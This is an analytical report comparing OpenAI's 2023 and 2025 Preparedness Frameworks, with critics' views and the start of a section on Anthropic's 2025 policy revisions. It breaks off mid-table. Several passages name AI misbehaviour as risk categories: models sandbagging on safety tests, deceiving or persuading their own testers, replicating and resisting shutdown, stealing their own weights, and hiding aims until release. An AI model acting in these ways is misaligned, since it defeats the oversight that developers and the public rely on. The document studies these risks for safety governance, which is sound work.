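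An Anthropic employee replied that no outside body could yet perform such an audit and that demanding one was "a fabricated option". Stein-Perlman answered that the company could give METR better access before release and let it publish its findings. Someone from METR then acknowledged that the organisation was short of staff and could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice. But this person wrote that companies' willingness to share access and information was the bigger constraint, and that Anthropic was among the companies that could do substantially more.

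## April 2025: the changes OpenAI announced and the reasons it gave

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, sixteen months after the first. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, "model autonomy" (a model acting, spreading or improving itself without human help), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated a model low, medium, high or critical for each kind of risk, both before and after adding safeguards.

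OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories, the kinds of dangerous capability that OpenAI measures before major releases and prepares safeguards for. They are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons, and the rest of model autonomy, to a new, less demanding tier called Research Categories. It kept only two capability levels, High and Critical.

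OpenAI promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" in its announcement post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework has a section on the reasons for the update, a box on the changed categories and a twelve-item changelog.

OpenAI gave four general reasons. It expected its models to become dangerous soon, so it could no longer rely on their limitations to keep them safe. It was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. More companies were building frontier models, which made it more important to share safety work. A year of experience had also given it "greater clarity on how to prioritize and approach categories of risk". Greater clarity could lead a company to either add or drop categories, so only the criteria OpenAI used to draw up the new list can explain it.

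### Five criteria for tracking a risk

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** there is a plausible account of how the capability would lead to severe harm.
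- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with those attackers, using the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It says it set the threshold this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. It gives no argument for the other four criteria, although it credits Meta's framework as a partial source in a footnote.

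OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same revision that cut the risk categories. Its changelog introduces the criteria in one item and updates the categories "accordingly" in the next. A risk may rightly fail these new criteria, but that alone can't explain why OpenAI changed its mind.

OpenAI's severity threshold hardly changed. In 2023 it defined catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". In April 2025 it kept the dollar figure and replaced "many" with "thousands". Under the 2023 definition, OpenAI had included persuasion in what it called a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

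### Persuasion

In the Beta, a model was rated high for persuasion if its output could sway people as effectively as "a country-wide change agent". OpenAI thought such a model could dramatically affect elections. A critical model could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which would make it "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". The first of the framework's two worked examples involved a high persuasion score. In it, OpenAI holds back the model until mitigations bring the score down to medium, and protects it from theft by foreign disinformation groups.

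In version 2, OpenAI says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and refers to its definition of severe harm. It says that many of these risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that it will handle them through other means, including the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It does not specify which of the five criteria persuasion fails.

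OpenAI points to the severity criterion. It defines severity by deaths, injuries and financial losses, so a stolen election would not qualify unless it led to one of these. That definition could exclude the high level, but the critical level is much harder to exclude because someone who controlled a nation-state could easily cause thousands of deaths.

Persuasion seems to pass two of the other tests, plausibility and "net new" risk. OpenAI had described a plausible path to harm. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. The "net new" test covers cost and scale, and OpenAI's original worry was that models would make persuasive content almost free, so the risk seems new even though talented demagogues existed before 2021.

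Measuring persuasion is a more serious difficulty. Seven weeks before the revision, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety report on a model that researches questions online, rated the model medium for persuasion. In one test, human raters scored arguments written by people and by models in reply to posts on a Reddit debating forum. The models' replies had roughly an 80–90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human reply. But OpenAI wrote that real influence also depends on how someone personalises and distributes the content, and on repeated exposure. It said it was "actively working to reconsider our approach to persuasion". In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, a Fortune article by Goldman and Kahn (2025), an anonymous safety researcher also thought persuasion was hard to evaluate before release, and considered it reasonable to deal with it through terms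 of service.

The new framework's Research Categories are partly for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. OpenAI put nuclear weapons there for that reason. If measurement was the problem with persuasion, OpenAI could have put it there too, but it left persuasion out of the framework.

The remaining requirement is that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought this was the only criterion that could technically exclude persuasion. He accepted part of the logic, because a harm is less urgent if people can correct it after it starts. But he argued that persuasion might be impossible to reverse because the people who would have to reverse it had been persuaded not to. At the critical level, a model could convince its own testers that it was harmless, and he thought a "society-level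 response" had no hope of dealing with such a model.

OpenAI announced the removal of the persuasion category plainly, in both the post and the changelog. Its stated reason concerns the clause it changed and, if one accepts its criteria, would lead one to expect a cut. But OpenAI could have focused on severe harm just as well by dropping only ordinary propaganda and keeping the critical level, which describes something far worse. The measures that replace the category don't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would withhold a model.

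The loss is somewhat smaller than it looks, because deception and social engineering, which the Beta also tested for under persuasion, reappear in the Research Categories. Deception is part of "Undermining Safeguards" and social engineering is part of "Long-range Autonomy".

Outside commentators disagreed about the change. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several think tanks, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Goldman and Kahn added that persuasive ability isn't necessarily dangerous, since researchers had used chatbots to make people question conspiracy theories. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had criticised Anthropic's revision six months earlier, approved of the removal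 in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025). He was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception, but less worried about the ability to change people's views, which OpenAI had focused on.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI explains this change better. It writes that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to build a weapon is classified, so a company can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Building one also requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which are hard to get.

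The difficulty with classified information was real, and OpenAI had already described it in the deep research system card. It had tested the model with 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and 87 that required expert knowledge, of which the model answered 74% correctly. OpenAI concluded that the model could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear or radiological weapon, but warned that it could not assess some steps without classified data. A full evaluation would need help from the US Department of Energy.

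The physical barriers explain less, because OpenAI knew about them when it wrote the Beta. OpenAI noted there that the materials for biological and chemical weapons were easier to get, but still tracked all four kinds of weapon.

A Research Category carries much weaker obligations than a Tracked Category. For a Tracked Category, OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds, tests each covered model against them, and can't release a model above the High threshold without adequate safeguards. For a Research Category, it sets no thresholds and promises to develop its understanding of the threat, work on better tests and share summaries "where feasible". The framework lists only a "potential response" for each Research Category. For nuclear and radiological weapons, that response is to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government. OpenAI commits to publishing capability evaluations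 only for Tracked Categories.

Lack of access to secret data is a stronger reason to avoid relying on precise tests than to drop the threshold, since OpenAI could have kept a rule based on cautious judgment. Mowshowitz proposed such a rule for the Research Categories in general, which would define both levels, assess them qualitatively for now, and treat any model that might be High as High. He could still "live with" the nuclear change because he considered biological weapons by far the biggest of the four threats.

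OpenAI says it still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons and tests whether they do.

### Splitting up model autonomy

The Beta had one category for several abilities that can develop separately. A model reached the critical level if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instruction, steal its own weights under current security, or do AI research entirely by itself. In version 2, OpenAI tracks only one of these abilities, the ability to speed up AI research, which it calls self-improvement. It moved two others to the Research Categories: long-range autonomy (carrying out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction) and autonomous replication and adaptation (a model copying itself, acquiring resources and resisting shutdown).

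OpenAI's stated reasons are that self-improvement is a distinct risk that requires different tests, and that the accounts of how the other two abilities would cause harm are "not yet sufficiently mature" for tracking.

The difference in tests fully explains why OpenAI split the category. A model might be excellent at research engineering and poor at renting servers, and a single score would not show this. But OpenAI could have made all three new categories Tracked Categories, so the case for demoting two of them depends on the claim that they are immature.

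That claim has some support. In the deep research system card, OpenAI described testing whether a model could complete tasks such as setting up a server to run another language model. It chose tasks that a highly autonomous model should manage before becoming dangerous, so failing them is evidence of safety, but passing them doesn't show that a model could survive on its own. But in the same document, OpenAI called replication "a key axis of our model autonomy threat model", seven weeks before demoting it. It had also set all its thresholds in 2023 while describing them as speculative.

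Mowshowitz strongly opposed this change. He cited RepliBench, a new set of tests, as evidence that models were already close to replicating autonomously. He objected more broadly to defending only against attacks that the company can describe in detail, because he expected that policy to fail against a model more capable than its developers. He suggested reusing the old wording on replication as the Critical threshold until OpenAI had something better.

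If OpenAI found that a model could replicate in the wild, the Beta barred the company from developing it further until mitigations had lowered the risk. Under version 2, OpenAI might respond to the same finding by making replication a Tracked Category, so it would have to write the rule after discovering the danger. Anthropic had made a similar change in October 2024, when it turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint for further testing.

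The Research Categories also include sandbagging, the ability to perform differently in safety tests than in real use, which the Beta didn't cover. If OpenAI detects sandbagging, its potential response is to find a way around it or to assume a conservative upper limit on what the model can do. Stein-Perlman welcomed the new tier, although he doubted that OpenAI had a real plan for models that undermine their safeguards.

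### "Low" and "medium"

OpenAI says in the changelog that it removed the two lower levels because they were "not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the Beta's central rule for releases was that "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed".

The rule was in use until shortly before the revision. OpenAI (2025) described it as current policy in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit that February, and repeated it later that month in the deep research system card. OpenAI also wrote in the card that it had strengthened its mitigations partly because the model had scored medium in all four categories, so a medium score had practical consequences even though it did not prevent release.

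A more charitable reading is that OpenAI never had to distinguish low models from medium ones when deciding whether to release them. The boundary that mattered was between medium and high, and it remains as the High threshold. Mowshowitz acknowledged this argument. Every model OpenAI was likely to build would be at least low, and everyone had agreed that medium models were acceptable.

He still regretted the loss of the lower levels, because they helped people compare models and ask how dangerous a medium one was. OpenAI had given a similar reason for having them in 2023, when it wrote that monitoring gradations of risk would help it "get in front of escalating threats". The deep research model was the first that OpenAI rated medium for cybersecurity, and readers of its system card could see that it had moved up a level. Under version 2, readers of a report would still see test scores, but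 would learn only that the model's risk level was below High.

### The new rules for release and development

| | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The model must score "medium" or below after mitigation | A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Further development | The model must score "high" or below after mitigation | A model with Critical capability needs such safeguards during development; OpenAI halts development until it has specified them |
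| Checking the safeguards | OpenAI repeats the capability tests on the safeguarded model | OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report on the ways harm could occur and how well each safeguard works |

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, whereas it had previously refused to release anything above medium. This makes the change sound larger than it was, because the old limit applied to a model's score after mitigation, while a High rating now describes its capability before safeguards. Under the Beta, OpenAI could already have released a very capable model once mitigations brought its score down to medium.

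Mowshowitz wrote that the edit was "not a functional change", but in the same passage he called it a large retreat. Both descriptions are defensible. The old text left open how OpenAI would lower a high risk score, and he had hoped the company would conclude that it had to remove the dangerous ability from the model. OpenAI now states in the changelog that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability".

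OpenAI has a good reason for changing how it checks safeguards. In the changelog, it calls the practice of repeating capability tests on a safeguarded model "flawed", and the deep research results support this. Before mitigation, the model scored above 20% in every category of a test on making biological weapons. After mitigation, it refused to answer and scored zero on the main steps. That zero is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get, and in other areas of risk outside testers had already got around some of the model's refusals. Stein-Perlman also called the old method "totally inadequate" and thought the new approach to misuse was sound.

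This reason explains why OpenAI changed its method but not why it dropped a fixed limit. OpenAI could have kept medium as the highest acceptable level of remaining risk and used better evidence to decide whether a model met it. Instead, its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal leaders, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Stein-Perlman objected that this standard would be equally correct for any dangerous model, so it doesn't specify how much assurance OpenAI requires. In its post, OpenAI said the revision set "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means. The Safeguards Reports do require more detail than the Beta did, including an assessment of the remaining risk, but they don't set a maximum for that risk.

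The wording for the Critical level, "halt further development", is blunter than anything in the Beta, but OpenAI had not yet written the safeguards that would end the halt. It expected to update the framework before any model became that capable. In August 2026, as its Astra model neared the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI announced another rewrite (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

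OpenAI's general reason about stronger models best explains the new safeguards against misaligned models, which pursue harmful aims of their own. The Beta had one sentence on the subject, and it applied only at the critical level. Version 2 requires protections before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI may argue, for example, that the model can't act autonomously, that it reliably follows instructions, or that monitors would catch misbehaviour. Stein-Perlman thought this much better than the old sentence, but he doubted that behavioural tests could show a model to be safe, since a model with hidden aims might behave well until its release.

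He and Mowshowitz both noticed that only the cybersecurity category clearly triggers these protections. OpenAI writes that "several" of its categories pose risks from misaligned models, so readers would expect the rule to cover more of them.

OpenAI gives a less convincing reason for dropping safety drills. Under the Beta, the Safety Advisory Group was to call for drills at least once a year, so that the company could practise responding to a fast-moving emergency and see how it held up under commercial pressure. In the changelog, OpenAI says it is "deprioritizing" drills in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards. But red-teaming doesn't show whether managers know what to do when a safeguard fails, as a drill would. "Deprioritizing" is also an understatement, since version 2 doesn't require any drills.

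### When a competitor releases a dangerous model

The Beta did not allow OpenAI to relax its safeguards because of what other companies did. Version 2 adds a marginal-risk clause, which applies if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its own safeguards for that capability on three conditions:

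- It judges that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a competitor's release could make the world more dangerous and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that danger. This explains a conditional exception well, and the first condition follows directly from it. OpenAI adds the third condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". It announced the clause clearly in its post, writing that it "may adjust our requirements". The changelog item is vaguer and presents the clause as clarifying a "focus on marginal risk".

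The clause is slightly broader than the reason OpenAI gave for it. OpenAI could invoke it when a competitor has developed a dangerous model but not released it, even though the public would have no access to that model. Anthropic's 2024 footnote had a similar flaw, since it covered rivals that were only on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI's version is otherwise tighter, because it includes a promise to remain more protective than the rival, which Anthropic did not make.

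Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a second, less conspicuous way. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to that judgment, so a rival's careless release could make weaker safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI having to announce an adjustment.

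Responding to the revision, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The AI critic Gary Marcus took the clause as a sign that none of the company's safety promises was "carved in stone". In the remarks Fortune printed, neither addressed the conditions.

The two reviewers who went through the text in detail were more favourable. Stein-Perlman called the section good. He didn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but he thought a promise to disclose an adjustment was better than no promise. He also thought the clause might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. Mowshowitz thought the clause could create good incentives, because OpenAI would have to draw attention to a rival's recklessness. He wanted OpenAI to name the rival and explain what the rival had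 done. He also feared that two companies might each accuse the other of acting recklessly first, and suggested that a trusted third party compare their safeguards.

### Mixed verdicts on the whole revision

Most of the critics found something to praise. In his newsletter, Stein-Perlman called version 2 "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". He preferred the new structure but thought the document was too vague to constrain OpenAI. Mowshowitz found "a lot to like" and thanked OpenAI for setting out its plans, but considered version 2 a step backwards overall. His main worry was that the company's leaders could overrule the Safety Advisory Group or rewrite the framework whenever they found it inconvenient. They had the same powers under the Beta, and in both versions the board could reverse their decisions.

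Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that it was useful for companies to share their thinking, but she feared a trend of giving risks lower priority just as models came closer to posing them. The evidence for this in OpenAI's case is mixed. OpenAI was most worried about biological weapons, and it kept that category, with a binding threshold. It had written in February that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to make known biological threats. It dropped persuasion, which was still rated medium, and it had not seen its models persuade far better than people.

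Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was "overall happy" that the company had updated the framework but complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. This change was missing from the changelog, which Mowshowitz warned his readers not to rely on.

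## April 2025: the changes OpenAI's list left out or described without a direction

OpenAI introduced the twelve items in its changelog with "Key changes include", so it did not present the list as complete. Four items begin with "Clarify", and most of the others describe something new, such as criteria, reports or safeguard guidelines. Only four mention anything OpenAI gave up: the two lower risk levels, the tracking of persuasion and nuclear weapons, the old way of checking safeguards, and safety drills.

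Zhu counted 42 material changes between the Beta and version 2. By Zhu's count, OpenAI announced 18, partly announced 14 and did not mention the other 10. Ten of the 42 changes were new commitments. Of the 32 that altered an old commitment, 30 weakened or removed it, including edits that weakened it in some ways and strengthened it in others.

### Two questions about fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples. A safety framework can require testers to fine-tune a copy of a model, for example on virology data, to find out how dangerous a determined person could make it. It can also require separate safety tests for any fine-tuned model that the developer releases as a product. Goldman and Kahn reported Steven Adler's complaint that OpenAI no longer required "safety tests of fine-tuned models", a phrase that could refer to either requirement.

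Adler probably meant the first. Before the revision, he had argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate their models' risks unless they test versions trained for a particular dangerous task. He wrote that only OpenAI had committed to such testing, and called its vision "laudable".

In the Beta, OpenAI promised that for every category of risk it would test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place", so that it could measure the "worst known case".

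Under version 2, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, using the strongest settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). It adjusts the tests to the access it expects attackers to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Testing a model without refusals shows what it can already do, but not what someone could teach it by fine-tuning it on specialised data. Because the policy mentions fine-tuning only as an example, OpenAI does not strictly promise to do it, even for models whose weights it releases.

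In the sixth changelog item, OpenAI says it will "provide more detail on our capability elicitation approach", meaning how it draws out a model's full ability. It also says it will "consider a range of techniques" to approximate what capable attackers could achieve. Readers could learn from this that the testing section had changed and that the standard was now based on expected attackers. But the item does not mention fine-tuning, and "more detail" suggests an addition, so nobody could tell from it that an unconditional promise had become conditional. OpenAI therefore announced the change only in part, and its announcement post does not mention fine-tuning either.

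Two of OpenAI's reasons could explain the edit. The first is the new standard itself. Someone who can only send messages to a model cannot retrain it, so testing a fine-tuned version would overstate what that person could do. This reasoning works for ordinary users but not for thieves, who could fine-tune a stolen model as they liked. OpenAI uses the same test results to decide whether a model needs stronger protection against theft, and that decision should assume an attacker who has the weights. In the Beta, OpenAI said that a model's risk before mitigation was meant to "guide the level of our security efforts".

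The second reason is the faster pace of releases. Fine-tuning is slow and costly because testers have to assemble specialised data, so this reason does explain why OpenAI would do less of it. But OpenAI also promised "periodic deeper dives" to check its automated tests. It could have included fine-tuning in those, perhaps once for each major model, without delaying every release.

A third explanation, which OpenAI did not give, is that it had never fully kept the promise. Days before the revision, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned only an older, less capable model for such tests. According to the passage Goldbach (2025) reproduces, the company had never reported how newer models such as o1 and o3-mini would score if fine-tuned. The Decoder added that the safety report for o3-mini mentioned only a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o. Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI had "ignored"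 this part of the Beta. Adler said more cautiously that the public evidence of follow-through was limited and that if OpenAI was not keeping the commitment, "the public deserves to know".

The Decoder reported that OpenAI defended its testing at the time by citing efficiency gains from automation. This answers critics who thought the company was testing too quickly, but it doesn't address fine-tuning. If the promise had proved too expensive, the revision was a natural place to say so, and doing so would have made "lessons learned" a specific reason that readers could check.

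OpenAI did use fine-tuning for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it released. METR (2025) reviewed the company's method for testing whether malicious fine-tuning could bring that model up to the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons or for cybersecurity. This fits the example in version 2 but is not evidence about models that OpenAI keeps on its own servers.

### The footnote on fine-tuned products

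A footnote covers models that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils (trains to imitate a larger model) or quantises (stores at lower numerical precision to cut running costs). If the original model was below the High threshold, the new one "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly.

The Beta had no such exemption. In it, OpenAI promised to test as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change". Zhu treats the footnote as an unannounced weakening, and none of the twelve items points to it.

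The pace of releases is a reasonable explanation for most of the models the exemption covers. Distilled and quantised models are usually no more capable than the originals, and testing every variant would take time away from models that matter more. Release pace is a weaker explanation for exempting fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can make a model much better at one subject, and OpenAI might have no reason to suspect this until it ran a test. The two edits also make each other worse, because if OpenAI never fine-tuned the original model during testing, its rating is weak evidence of what a fine-tuned version could do.

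Version 2 still covers some fine-tuning. Letting customers fine-tune an existing model counts as a change in how OpenAI deploys it, and requires a new assessment if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI should state the conditions behind each rating, for example that a model is safe to release only if nobody can fine-tune it.

### Outside access and audits

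In the Beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases", so that outsiders could test its models in more depth. It never specified how much access or for how long, but it attached no conditions to the promise.

In version 2, OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release "warrants deeper testing" and if they are "available and feasible". A similar clause covers outside stress-testing of its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to seek independent expert opinions. Version 2 no longer makes a general promise of government access. Zhu first coded that promise as removed, but changed the code to weakened because the clause on outside evaluators partly overlaps with it. Neither the changelog nor the post mentions the change.

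OpenAI's reasons do not explain this edit. One of them, that sharing safety work matters more as the number of frontier developers grows, would suggest giving outsiders more access. More frequent releases might justify not inviting outsiders to test each one, but the Beta never required outside testing of every release.

Audits changed in much the same way. The Beta said that qualified, independent third parties would audit OpenAI's test results and mitigations, at intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group or when the company's leaders or board asked. Both worked examples in the Beta include an audit, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found", so the condition that outside testers be available was not entirely new in 2025. The larger change is that OpenAI now decides whether a release needs outside testing. Stein-Perlman called the new terms "weaker but more honest", because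 he thought OpenAI had ignored the old commitment.

OpenAI still requires outside auditors to check its security controls regularly for models with High capability, and says it will summarise the findings publicly. These checks concern whether someone could steal a model, not whether OpenAI has measured the model's abilities correctly.

METR's review of gpt-oss-120b is an example of how optional outside involvement can work. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR made 17, which went to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders had a real part in the testing, but OpenAI decided when to involve them and set the scope. Mowshowitz worried about this discretion and complained that OpenAI had recently been giving outside testers very little time.

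### The thresholds, compared

OpenAI's second changelog item defines the two remaining levels. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors", while Critical ones create a risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector". The item does not list the changes to individual thresholds, some of which are large.

| Threshold | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Anyone with basic training can create a threat, or an expert can develop a novel one | Novices can create known threats, with help well beyond the tools of 2021 | Mixed |
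| Biological and chemical, Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, anyone can create a known one, or the model can do the whole process itself | The same, without "anyone can create a known one" | Weaker |
| Cybersecurity, High | The model finds high-value flaws in hardened targets and shows how to exploit them, or carries out an attack from a detailed plan | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Mixed |
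| Cybersecurity, Critical | Working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects", or novel attack strategies carried out from start to finish | Such attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", or the same second condition | Stronger |
| AI research, Critical | The model can do AI research fully autonomously | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or progress runs at five times its 2024 speed for several months | Weaker |

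Under the Beta, a model that let anyone create a known biological or chemical threat was Critical, and OpenAI could develop it further only if mitigations brought the risk down to high. Version 2 dropped that clause, so the same model is High. OpenAI must secure it and add safeguards before releasing it, but can continue developing it.

The second changelog item explains this edit fairly well. A known pathogen is not a new kind of threat, however many people can make it, so the cut follows from applying the new definition to the old text. But OpenAI doesn't argue for putting novelty ahead of scale. In 2023 it rated a model Critical if it let anyone make these weapons, because that would "maximally extend accessibility". It could have kept this as a separate route to Critical and defined the levels just as clearly.

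The definition does less to explain another cut. In the Beta, a model was rated High if it helped an expert develop any novel threat, even a weak one. Version 2 covers novel threats only at the Critical level, and only if they are highly dangerous, so weak ones no longer count toward either level. OpenAI may have dropped them because they would not cause severe harm, but it had included them in the Beta because it considered such help "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats".

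Mowshowitz nevertheless thought OpenAI had made the biological thresholds stronger and more sensible. He is right about one part of the High threshold, which compares a model with the tools of 2021 and so keeps the standard from weakening as other companies release better chatbots. Anthropic's 2024 policy had no fixed baseline. OpenAI left this improvement out of its changelog too.

The list also left out that the Critical threshold for cybersecurity had become clearly stricter. A model that could break into many hardened systems would now reach it, even if it could not break into all software, so OpenAI would have to halt development sooner. OpenAI's general expectation that models would soon become dangerous is a good reason for this change. Stein-Perlman still considered the threshold extremely high, and Mowshowitz thought the cybersecurity thresholds had been reworded but were essentially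 unchanged. Stein-Perlman also worried that the word "automating" in the High threshold would exclude a model that made human hackers far more effective without replacing them.

For AI research, OpenAI still sets the Critical level at full automation but defines it more demandingly. The Beta's example was a model that could, by itself, find and confirm a way to halve the computing power needed for a given result. The new version requires either a superhuman research scientist, which is well beyond that, or AI that produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. Mowshowitz calculated that at least three generations could pass before OpenAI knew it had reached the second threshold. OpenAI calls that threshold a "lagging indicator" and relies on the first for earlier warning, but Mowshowitz thought a model that met the first would already be far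 too dangerous.

None of the stated reasons explains the higher threshold. The new definition of Critical would fit either a fully autonomous AI researcher or a superhuman one, since both would be unprecedented.

OpenAI also removed a Critical threshold for models that could steal their own weights "under current prevailing security". Mowshowitz thought the cybersecurity category still covered this ability. That is plausible for a model that can break into hardened systems, but no threshold in version 2 mentions models stealing their own weights.

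### When OpenAI tests, and what it looks for

The Beta required new tests "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough", including during training. Version 2 has no trigger tied to computing power. OpenAI tests every frontier model before public release, and also tests some updates and internal systems. During development, it will test a version only if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release.

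The changelog does not mention that OpenAI removed the Beta's two triggers, one based on computing power and the other on algorithmic breakthroughs. OpenAI's stated reasons partly explain the removal. It wrote that advances in reasoning can "unlock new capabilities without as much training", which makes computing power a poorer guide to danger. That is a good argument against relying on computing power alone, but better reasoning methods would seem to be a clear case of an algorithmic breakthrough, which the second trigger covered. OpenAI could have kept both triggers and added tests before each release.

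The new rule also depends on what counts as a frontier model. Goldman and Kahn reported that, in the week of the revision, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider the model a frontier model. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. But the new scope explicitly includes AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier. Stein-Perlman welcomed this change, another improvement missing from the changelog.

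Testing during development now depends on forecasts, yet OpenAI dropped much of what the Beta said about making them. Under the Beta, the Preparedness team was responsible for forecasting changes in risk and reporting monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leaders and the board, though OpenAI could change how often it reported. Version 2 does not mention the monthly report or assign the forecasting to anyone. Stein-Perlman thought the Beta was better on this point, and he also wanted a safety buffer. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, but it does not say how large an allowance it will make for this.

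OpenAI also dropped its commitment to search for "unknown unknowns". In the Beta, it promised to keep looking for catastrophic risks outside its four categories and gave them their own row in its sample scorecard. It now promises to review its categories "periodically" or when it learns something significant. OpenAI's sharper focus on particular risks could explain why unidentified risks no longer have a row, since nobody can set a threshold for them. That focus is a weaker reason to search less, because a company has to find a risk before it can decide whether the risk matters.

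Critics disagreed about the removal of the category for unknown dangers. Mowshowitz thought the Beta had been right to include it, and objected that OpenAI would now revise the framework only after a danger became known. Stein-Perlman was glad it was gone, because he thought it had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

### What "clarify the governance process" covers

The last changelog item describes the role of the Safety Advisory Group but leaves out that the board and employees now receive less information automatically. Under the Beta, the board was to get documentation "without needing to proactively ask". In version 2, a board committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. Employees could previously see reports and decisions, with some redactions, and may now ask for a summary.

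Both edits change who receives what information, so clarity does not explain them. Secrecy might justify limiting what employees see, but the Beta already allowed redactions for that purpose, and secrecy is no reason to send less to the board.

OpenAI also added duties in the same part of the framework to investigate reported violations, review the framework at least once a year, and publish its test results and its reasoning for major releases. The changelog doesn't list these duties. The announcement post mentions publishing results, but not the investigations or the annual review.

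## Spring 2025: Anthropic's two smaller revisions before a major model release

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy twice in the two months before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.1 took effect on March 31, 2025, and version 2.2 on May 14, according to Anthropic's online version history. The launch post, *Introducing Claude 4* (Anthropic, 2025), is dated May 22. The company activated the safeguards "as part of launching Claude Opus 4", according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

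Both revisions were far shorter than the 2024 rewrite, and Anthropic gave fairly specific reasons for them. The second became controversial mainly because of its timing.

### New thresholds in version 2.1

Anthropic wrote in the changelog that version 2.1 "clarifies which Capability Thresholds would require enhanced safeguards" beyond ASL-3. The 2024 text had one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for AI research. A model could cross the research threshold in two very different ways. Anthropic added a second CBRN threshold and split the research threshold in two.

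| Ability | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantially helping a moderately resourced state to develop CBRN weapons | No threshold | New threshold (CBRN-4), for which Anthropic expects to require ASL-4 safeguards | Stronger |
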